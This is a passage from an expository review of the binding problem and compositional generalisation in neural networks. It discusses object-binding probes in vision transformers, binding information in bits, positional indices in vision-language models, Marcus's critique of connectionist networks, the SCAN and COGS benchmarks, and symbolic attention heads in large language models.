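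They then trained one copy of the model to answer directly and another to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Each copy learned from 2,000 scenes of 50 objects with at most one target, and both were nearly perfect on such scenes. When there were more targets, which should make the task easier, only the copy that wrote down the objects still succeeded. The direct copy had apparently learned a statistical shortcut. For counting, both copies learned from scenes with at most ten objects. On scenes with more objects, the direct copy's accuracy fell to zero, while the other copy continued to do well.

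This supports Treisman and Gelade's remedy of dealing with objects one at a time. But the training answers for the pointing copy also named every object's colour and shape, so the two copies differed in what they learned as well as in how they looked at the images. Describing objects one by one is not enough, since Campbell and colleagues told their models to describe each shape before answering and the models still made mistakes.

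### Which patches belong together

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. One object usually covers many patches. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi et al., 2025) examines whether the vectors for two patches show that the patches belong to the same object.

The best probe maps both vectors into a smaller space and takes their inner product there, much as attention compares a query with a key. A linear probe, which scores each patch separately and adds the scores, did worse. To see why, suppose the patches of one object are marked +1 and those of another −1. Two patches belong together if the product of their marks is positive, but no weighted sum of the two marks can separate the matching pairs from the others.

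In photographs, the probe reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on DINOv2-Large, a model that learns to give similar representations to different views of one image. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 per cent. The model has no built-in slots, so a network can represent which patches form an object without them, at least much of the time.

Li and colleagues also made a test image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe tended to separate the individual cars. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the cars together, and information about position also faded. Li and colleagues suggest that the model needs location to tell duplicates apart and drops it afterwards. This would agree with Treisman and Gelade on the importance of location, though the evidence comes largely from one image.

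Randomly shuffling the patches' markers, the parts of their vectors that the probe reads, made the model's output less useful for outlining individual objects. The overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 35 to 28 per cent. Replacing each patch's marker with the average for its object raised the overlap to 37 per cent. The marker therefore seems useful, but the shuffling may have moved other information too, and Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that binding causes good performance.

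Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found large differences in the probe's performance that a single accuracy figure does not show. For DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, the probability the probe gave that two patches of one object belonged together fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. Accuracy was 97.5 per cent for objects of two to four patches and 61.6 per cent for the largest. The probe also mistook two objects for one about 12 or 13 percentage points more often when they were of the same kind, roughly twice the gap found by simply comparing the vectors' similarity.

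Singal interprets the decline with distance as a limit on the range of binding. But nearby patches usually belong to the same object, and patch vectors contain information about position, so a probe may learn to rate distant pairs as less likely to match even if the model has marked them correctly. Training the probe on matching and non-matching pairs that are equally far apart would prevent it from using distance as a cue.

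### Following an outline

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) examined the continuity of an object's outline as one possible cue for which patches the model marks. They made images of two identical blobs a few pixels apart, so that colour, texture and shape could not distinguish them. They trained probes of the same kind to tell whether two patches came from the same blob, then tested the probes on new blobs and on scrambled ones, whose patches they had rotated or rearranged to break the outline.

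The table sets their results, in per cent, beside those of Li and colleagues, who used larger versions of the models.

| Model | Training task | Photographs | Intact blobs | Scrambled blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match different views of an image | 90.2 | 98.7 | 87.2 |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2 | 95.5 | 84.7 |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 |
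| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 76.3 | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| Always the commoner answer | None | 72.6 | 50.1 | About 50 |

All seven models that Tartaglini and Lepori tested did 6 to 12 points better on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Part of the difference may arise because the probes were trained only on intact blobs. Accuracy on scrambled blobs was still far above chance, so the models also use other cues, such as closeness.

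MAE stood out by doing best on blobs and worst on photographs. This may be because filling in a missing patch requires continuing the lines around it. That would help with a plain blob, but it would not be enough to group a striped shirt, which has many internal edges, with the wearer's face. This explanation is a guess, but it would account for how a training task can teach a model about outlines without teaching it much about objects.

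To find the attention heads that follow outlines, Tartaglini and Lepori slid one patch of a blob's edge until it lined up with its neighbours. They measured how much the neighbouring patches attended to it, and compared this with a control in which they rotated the patch. Some heads attended several times as much to the aligned patch as to the rotated one. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, and heads that scored highly on blobs also tended to score highly on open curves and photographs.

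Removing the five highest-scoring heads reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. In at least one layer of each model, this effect was typically more selective than that of removing random heads. The researchers call these results "positive, but somewhat preliminary", partly because many models have more than five such heads. The heads show one way to compute a grouping, which Shadlen and Movshon found missing from the synchrony account. However, grouping by following smooth edges would still fail on their overlapping arrows.

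### Which features belong together

Grouping the patches that form an object is different from binding features such as colour to that object. A model could mark a circle's patches as a group but lose their colour, or represent that a blue circle is present without recording where it is.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure the second kind of knowledge in bits. They list every possible object, such as "blue circle", and define binding information as

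I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

Here O records which of these objects are in the scene, and Z is the model's representation. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a scene is equally likely to be a red square with a blue circle or a blue square with a red circle. H(O) is then 1 bit. A plain sum of features is the same for both scenes, so it removes none of this uncertainty. If a probe can identify the scene from the representation with 90 per cent confidence, the representation removes about 0.53 bits.

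Huang and colleagues used test images containing 18 objects, drawn from six colours and six shapes. The test set had 39.9 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the features rules out some objects, so they also calculated how much binding information remains once the features are known. They compared DINOv2's patches with its summary token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image.

| Representation and probe | Binding information (bits) | Share of the total (per cent) | Share beyond the features (per cent) |
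|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| All patches, attention | 36.8 | 92.2 | 94.1 |

The probe for the patches used attention to weight them, and its highest weight almost always fell on the object in question. The objects did not overlap, so their positions in the image already kept them mostly separate, as token positions do in a text. The summary token has to hold all 18 objects in a single vector, and it loses about half of the binding information.

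If the summary token contained a full tensor product of each object's colour and shape, a linear probe could detect a red square by taking the token's inner product with the code for "red square". The linear probe found almost nothing beyond the individual features, which is evidence against this kind of code.

A code that binds features to places would fit better. Suppose the vector contains red ⊗ place for every red thing and square ⊗ place for every square. Unbinding with "red" gives the places that contain red, and unbinding with "square" gives those that contain squares. The inner product of the two results is large if they share a place. Huang and colleagues tried a quadratic probe of this form, with one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape, and it lost only 2.4 of the 17.9 bits. Whether the shared element is location remains untested, and an arbitrary tag for each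 object would work equally well.

This may also explain a well-known weakness of CLIP. Huang and colleagues cite several studies, including work by Martha Lewis and others, in which models did markedly worse when objects were cluttered or shared features. CLIP compares an image with a caption by taking the inner product of two summary vectors, so for any given caption the score is a linear function of the image vector. If that vector resembles DINOv2's summary, the comparison would miss most of the binding information, even though a quadratic probe could find it.

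When Huang and colleagues gave CLIP a finer grid by raising its input resolution, the share of binding information beyond the features rose from 48 to 56 per cent on a similar set of coloured shapes. Their measure for CLIP combined the summary token with an average of the patches. With the same measure, DINOv2's share fell from 59 to 45 per cent as objects hid more of one another.

### Where a vision-language model gets its positions

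A vision-language model passes patch vectors from an image encoder to a language model. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that such models bind features through spatial indices that don't depend on content, and traced binding errors to failures of these indices. Cui and colleagues asked which of the two components supplies the indices.

Researchers showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. They then replaced the vector at the last token with the one from a run on a different image and question. In Qwen2-VL 7B, doing this at layers 20 to 22 made the model look to the position of the other question's answer, but name the colour at that position in the original image. From layer 23, the model gave the answer colour from the other image. The last token therefore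 held a pointer to the square's position before it held the colour, as in the lookbacks that language models use for text.

Linear probes could read a square's place in the order as soon as its patches left the image encoder. The same probes gave consistent results for the empty background in strips running through each square. To test whether the model used this information, Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right sides of the image while keeping each colour where it was. Swapping only the squares' patches had no reliable effect, but swapping the whole strips reversed the model's answer. An experimenter who edited only the squares' patches would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the encoder's positions.

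Next they removed the encoder's order information by replacing each square with one of the same colour from the middle of an otherwise empty image, and the background with that of an empty image. Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 100 to 60 per cent (chance was 33 per cent). Patching the squares in the middle layers now changed the answer, so the language model can build its own order codes when the encoder doesn't supply them.

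Four of the five models relied mainly on the encoder. The exception, Pixtral 12B, seems to build the order in its language model. It answered correctly about the squares only 55 per cent of the time, while the others scored at least 98 per cent. Pixtral differs from them in several ways, but a weak signal from its encoder would explain both findings.

Finally, Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to every patch of ordinary photographs that two smaller models had got wrong. This corrected 40 per cent of Gemma 3 4B's failures and 54 per cent of Qwen2-VL 2B's, compared with 10 and 13 per cent for random directions. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers used the strength that worked best for each image. With a strength chosen on other images, the probes' directions corrected 22 to 38 per cent of failures, and random directions up to 19 per cent.

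It is unclear why the edit works. As the paper describes it, the edit makes the same addition to every patch, so the differences between patches on the left and right don't change. Perhaps it makes the language model rely more on position.

### Encoder, training task or language model

Binding can fail at any of these three points, and which is most likely depends on the model and the image. For separate objects on a plain background, DINOv2's patches keep nearly all the binding information, so the encoder isn't the cause of failures there. The encoder is a more likely cause when objects overlap, when several fall within one patch, or when a later system receives only the summary token.

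The training task probably matters too. CLIP learns by comparing summaries of images and captions, and many captions can be matched to the right image from the features alone. It rarely has to distinguish a picture of a red car and a blue bicycle from one of a blue car and a red bicycle. MAE's poor result on photographs also suggests that the task matters, although the models in that comparison were also trained on different data.

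Qwen2.5-VL's attention to near matches in crowded displays suggests that the problem lies instead in retrieval, the step in which the language model locates an object. Training the model to point reduced the problem, but Haputhanthri and colleagues retrained all of its weights, so the encoder may have improved as well. Repeating the training with the encoder frozen would test whether the gain depends on changes to the encoder.

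To check a trained vision-language model directly, a researcher could collect images for which it reports the wrong colour and run the patch probe on the patch vectors that its language model received. If the probe recovers the right colour, the error arose after the encoder. If the probe gives the same wrong colour, better attention in the language model is unlikely to help.

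## New combinations of known parts

A network can memorise combinations that are common in its training data, so binding matters most when a combination is new. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus argued that the neural networks psychologists then used could not extend even a simple rule such as "x is x" to items outside their training. He developed the argument in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001).

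### A network trained on even numbers

Marcus built a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy strings of ten binary digits. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible strings, it learned the task. He then trained it only on even numbers, whose binary strings end in 0, and tested it on odd numbers. Given ten 1s, it produced nine 1s and a 0. Adding hidden units or layers did not help, nor did changing the learning rate or the order of the examples.

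In informal tests on a shorter version, people consistently copied the final 1 as well. Marcus accepted that the network's answer was reasonable, since the last digit had been 0 in every training example, but argued that people generalise differently.

The failure follows from the standard learning algorithm, backpropagation. It changes the weight from one unit to another by

learning rate × error signal of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit.

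The last input unit was always at 0 during training, so this product was 0 and the unit's outgoing weights kept their random starting values. The last output unit learned to stay off. The other nine output units learned to copy, but the formula for the last output unit's weights doesn't include their targets or activity. Marcus called this limitation training independence.

Marcus defined a network's training space as all the inputs made up of feature values that occurred in training. For a network trained only on even numbers, this space includes even numbers left out of training but no odd numbers. The space also depends on the task. Marcus trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd ones included, and then to reverse the even ones. It still could not reverse the odd ones. People who learn that W X H becomes H X W, and that H K X becomes X K H, have no trouble reversing S O C.

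He found the same failure with words. A recurrent network learned sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", but did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Training it on more words would not have helped it with a word it had not been trained on.

Networks of this kind can also give a sensible answer without having learned a rule. After training on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, one network activated Mary and Susan equally, at about 0.70, when given "John blickets". Marcus then trained it on "John blickets Susan", and it became less likely to predict Mary. A person who learned that John can blicket Susan would be just as willing as before to accept that he can blicket Mary.

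### What the argument assumes

Marcus's networks had a separate unit for each digit or word. If a network instead represents each word with features that other words share, a new word may use only features that have already been trained. Marcus replied that some new items will always have an untrained feature. He added that shared features bring back the superposition catastrophe, because a network that predicts two possible next words at once can't tell which features belong to which word. This second objection is weak against a language model, which can use overlapping vectors internally and still give every token its own probability in the output. Language models also split an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into smaller tokens that appeared in training.

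The argument also assumes that the network learns the weights of each unit separately. A tiny network that moves along the string and copies one digit at a time would handle odd numbers perfectly. Marcus agreed, but thought such a network implements a symbolic program that repeats "copy this digit". He took the same view of a single unit that passes on a number unchanged, and he accepted that SHRUTI and LISA could extend rules freely because they have variables built in. His claim was therefore that a network without built-in machinery for variables can't learn such a rule from a realistic amount of data.

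A transformer does not meet this second assumption, because it applies the same matrices at every position. Some transformers also use the same vector to read a word and to score it as a possible answer. Suppose the vector for "rose" is (1, 0) and the vector for "blicket", still at its random starting value, is (0.6, 0.8). If attention copies the blicket vector to the last position and the model scores each word by its inner product with that vector, "blicket" gets 1 and "rose" gets 0.6. The model gives the right answer although it has never trained on the word. In practice, training tends to lower the scores of words that are never the answer, which could make this copying fail. So Marcus's proof does not cover transformers, but experiments are needed to find out whether they learn to copy in this general way.

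### Jumping twice and eating hedgehogs

*Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known behavioural test. A network reads a command and has to write out the actions. "Turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on some commands and tested them on others.

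COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, tests role-filler binding more directly. The network has to translate an English sentence into logical notation. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives the example "A hedgehog ate the cake", whose translation states that x₁ is a hedgehog, x₄ is the cake, x₁ is the agent of the eating, and x₄ is its theme (the thing eaten). A word such as "hedgehog" may occur only as a subject in training and then appear as an object in the test.

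The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for recurrent networks are averages from *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), and those for COGS come from *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

| Test | Missing from training | Type of network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
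| SCAN, random | A random fifth of the commands | Recurrent | 100 |
| SCAN, jump | Every command that combines "jump" with other words | Recurrent | 12.5 |
| SCAN, around right | Every command that combines "around" with "right" | Recurrent | 2.5 |
| COGS, ordinary | Individual sentences, but no kind of combination | Transformer | 96 to 99 |
| COGS, generalisation | Certain combinations of known words and structures | Transformer | 16 to 35 |

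A weakness of the jump test is that "jump" occurs only alone in training, so a network could reasonably learn that it doesn't combine with anything, much as Marcus's network learned that the last digit is always 0. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni were among the researchers who criticised the original test and designed new versions that rearrange familiar words. In the "around right" version, both words appear in many other training commands, yet the network scored even lower.

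SCAN also has a version in which the test commands need longer action sequences than any in training. Recurrent networks did very badly on it, and convolutional networks scored near 0 per cent. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) attributes the convolutional networks' score to position codes that don't extend beyond the lengths in training. A network with such codes could fail this version even if it binds every word correctly.

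Later methods raised the scores substantially. In 2023, Lake and Baroni published one based on meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks, for example with words that change meaning from task to task, so that it practises working out a new system from a few examples. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that meta-learning methods, including this one, bring transformers' scores above 70 per cent on the hardest versions of SCAN and COGS. Other methods achieve nearly perfect scores, but they either add training examples or change the architecture in ways that may not work outside these tests.

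MIRAGE, the system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), reached 99.59 per cent on SCAN after training only on randomly generated grammars. At test time it receives a specification of SCAN's grammar, so it must apply the rules but doesn't have to discover them. In the same experiments, transformers trained on SCAN itself failed on longer commands and new templates.

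*CompoST* (2025) concludes that difficulty with new combinations persists across architectures, including large transformers. But the results it cites come from older models such as BERT, so they are weak evidence about the language models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers still use SCAN and COGS to compare training methods, but for large language models the tests no longer measure what they were designed to measure. A model trained on much of the web has seen the word "hedgehog" as a grammatical object many times, and its training data may have included SCAN's commands together with their answers. Its failures are still informative, but when it succeeds, the combination may not have been new.

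### Rules over arbitrary tokens

A test with arbitrary tokens largely avoids this problem. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "iac, ilege, iac", then "ptest, yi, ptest", then "ks, ixe". The rule is ABA, so the next token should be "ks". Under the rule ABB it would be "ixe". Each prompt uses six different tokens chosen at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are about 10³⁰ such prompts, so hardly any can have appeared in training.

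Llama 3.1 70B was right 95 per cent of the time after two examples. Yang and colleagues explain this with three kinds of attention head that work in sequence.

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the last item of each example with the items before it. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac". The value that the head fetches from there encodes the place of that token in the example, not the token itself. The head thereby marks the item as "same as the first", which is what A means here.
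2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last items of the earlier examples, find A there and predict that A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, use A as a pointer to the first item of the unfinished example and fetch "ks".

The last step requires the model to have bound "ks" to A. Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this with something like the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found, but they did not test this assumption.

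To find the first two kinds of head, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. One prompt follows ABA and ends with "ks, ixe", and the other follows ABB and ends with "ixe, ks", so the answer to both is "ks". The researchers copied a head's output from the second prompt into the first. The answer should remain "ks" if the output encodes the token, but change to "ixe" if it encodes "same as the second item". The answer changed in early layers at the ends of the examples and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the account predicts. For retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped only the last two tokens. Copying a head's output should then carry over the token itself, and it did so in later layers.

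They also removed heads one after another, starting with those that had shown the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed other heads instead, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

The variables are not completely abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head also contain some information about the particular tokens. But a probe trained to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98 per cent accurate on a completely different set, so at least part of the output represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are.

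Yang and colleagues looked for these heads in 13 models. The nine from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families were nearly perfect after ten examples and had all three kinds. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Llama 3.1 70B also used the three stages for analogies between letter strings and between words, such as antonyms. But the heads that mattered for word analogies were often different, so the model seems to have several circuits of the same design rather than one general device for variables.

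### How far this answers Marcus

The prompts resemble Marcus's example of S O C. The model infers a rule from a few items and applies it to items not in the examples, without any change to its weights. Marcus said the networks he studied couldn't do this, however much they were trained.

But the model has already trained on every one of these tokens, both as input and as output, and ordinary text gives it a lot of practice in repeating earlier words. Marcus's network, by contrast, had never had to produce the word "blicket". The experiment therefore shows that a trained network can apply a rule to new combinations of familiar tokens, but it does not test the rule on a token outside training.

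Marcus could also say that the three kinds of head implement symbol manipulation, since they have variables, values and an operation that copies a value. Yang and colleagues more or less agree. They say their results support the old view that human-like reasoning needs symbols, but count against the view that the symbolic machinery must be innate. It is still disputed whether the transformer's design already contains that machinery. Attention compares items and copies one of them, which is much of what a rule like ABA requires.

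Li and Webb tested this by training networks from scratch on ABA and ABB. One transformer had separate weights at each position for the processing that follows attention. Another used a single matrix to produce queries, keys and values, and a third replaced the inner product with a small network. The researchers then changed the mark for the rule in each network's activations. The first two transformers always switched to the answer the other rule requires, as the standard transformer did, and the third switched about 90 per cent of the time. A network without attention also switched every time.

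This is good evidence that attention isn't necessary, but even the network without attention does not meet Marcus's assumptions. It uses the same vector for a token wherever the token occurs in the input and when scoring it as an answer, so learning about a token in one place can affect how the network handles it elsewhere. A fairer test of Marcus's argument would give each token a separate vector for each input position and another for the output.

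### Compositional codes without compositional behaviour

McCoy and colleagues tested their formula on role-filler pairs that they had left out of the fit, but the networks had already been trained on those pairs. Testing whether a network can handle an unfamiliar pair requires withholding that pair from the network's training data, as COGS does with "hedgehog" as an object.

McCoy and colleagues explain how a network could pass the first test and fail the second. Their example is word2vec, a 2013 model that consists of a table with one vector for each word. In its best-known result, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes close to "queen". Suppose man is (1, 0), woman is (0, 1) and king is (3, 2). Queen should then be (2, 3). The table's design doesn't ensure this, because each entry can be any vector. Training produces the regular arrangement, but only among words that occur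 in the training text. If "queen" never occurs there, its entry stays wherever it started, perhaps at (−0.4, 0.1).

McCoy and colleagues offer this as an illustration and leave open whether it applies to more complex networks. A transformer computes the vector for "hedgehog as object" from the word and its context, using weights that it also uses for other words, rather than looking it up in a table. Something similar could still happen. Suppose that one matrix processes subjects using the first half of a word's vector, and another processes objects using the second half. "Cat" occurs in both roles, so training shapes its whole vector. "Hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, so the second half of its vector stays random. The code for familiar pairs would fit a role-filler formula perfectly, but the network would still fail on a sentence in which something eats a hedgehog. This would be an instance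 of Marcus's training independence in a network with a compositional code.

A researcher could check this by training a network on data in which hedgehogs never appear as objects, then fitting the formula to the remaining pairs. The formula predicts the vector the missing pair would have if it followed the network's rule. The researcher then replaces the network's own vector for that pair with the predicted one. If the network now answers correctly, the fault lies in how it encodes the new pair. If it still fails, a later step has learned to work only with familiar combinations.

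In some of their experiments, Li and Webb withheld combinations during training. Half of the tokens occurred only as A and the other half only as B, and the test reversed these roles. Transformers trained this way with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the test, although they did well on new sequences with the usual roles. With larger vocabularies, they passed. The networks without attention showed the same pattern and were perfect with 10,000 tokens.

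A larger vocabulary may help because its token vectors cover the space more densely. When a token appears in a new role, the weights for that role have already been trained on many similar vectors. Given enough variety, shared features seem to be enough for new pairings of known tokens with known roles. Marcus doubted that they could solve the problem in general, and he may still be right about truly new features.

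### Architecture or training

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematicity to follow from the architecture of the mind, but it does not follow from the architecture of the networks described here. Li and Webb's standard transformer learned the rule and developed symbol abstraction heads when trained on millions of ABA and ABB sequences, although it has the same layout as the smallest GPT-2, which did poorly in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template.

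The same design also gave very different results on different data. Li and Webb stopped each comparison when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy and then changed its mark for the rule.

| Vocabulary | Rules in training | Answers that switched (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2 | 0 |
| 100 tokens | 2 | 5 |
| 100 tokens | 10 | 95 |
| 500 tokens or more | 2 | Close to 100 |

The networks in the first two rows gave right answers without relying on an abstract mark for the rule. When the researchers continued training far beyond this point, the share that switched rose sharply. The architecture mainly affected speed. The transformer needed about 20,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, while the network without attention needed about 40,000.

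These small networks learned only the first of the three mechanisms found in large language models. To apply the rule, they rotated the vector at the last position so that the right token moved into the part that determines the answer. Li and Webb suspect that the other two kinds of head develop only when training includes more varied rules. If so, the training data determine how a network becomes systematic as well as whether it does.

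The effect of variety held for several kinds of variety and for networks with very different designs. It occurs because memorising stops working when there are too many combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn could object that this makes systematicity an accident of training, but the effect doesn't depend on each network getting its own lucky set of examples, and we can use the explanation to predict when behaviour will be systematic and when it won't. In the Classical theory, symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either, so it is unfair to require that a network's architecture alone guarantee it. It is still fair to expect any theory to explain why people have so few gaps in their systematicity.

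Training may be a less complete explanation for people. Marcus cites a study in which children under 23 months heard a made-up noun only as a subject and then used it as an object. He also cites his own finding that seven-month-old infants generalise simple patterns to new words, though McClelland and Plaut replied that the infants could have relied on statistical information. Li and Webb's networks needed about 100,000 different sequences before the mark for the rule fully controlled their answers, and McCoy and colleagues note that language models receive orders of magnitude more language than children do. Children may need some built-in preference for variables to learn so much from so little. Researchers could test this by training networks on as much speech as a two-year-old has heard, with certain nouns never appearing as objects, and checking whether the networks use those nouns as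 objects.
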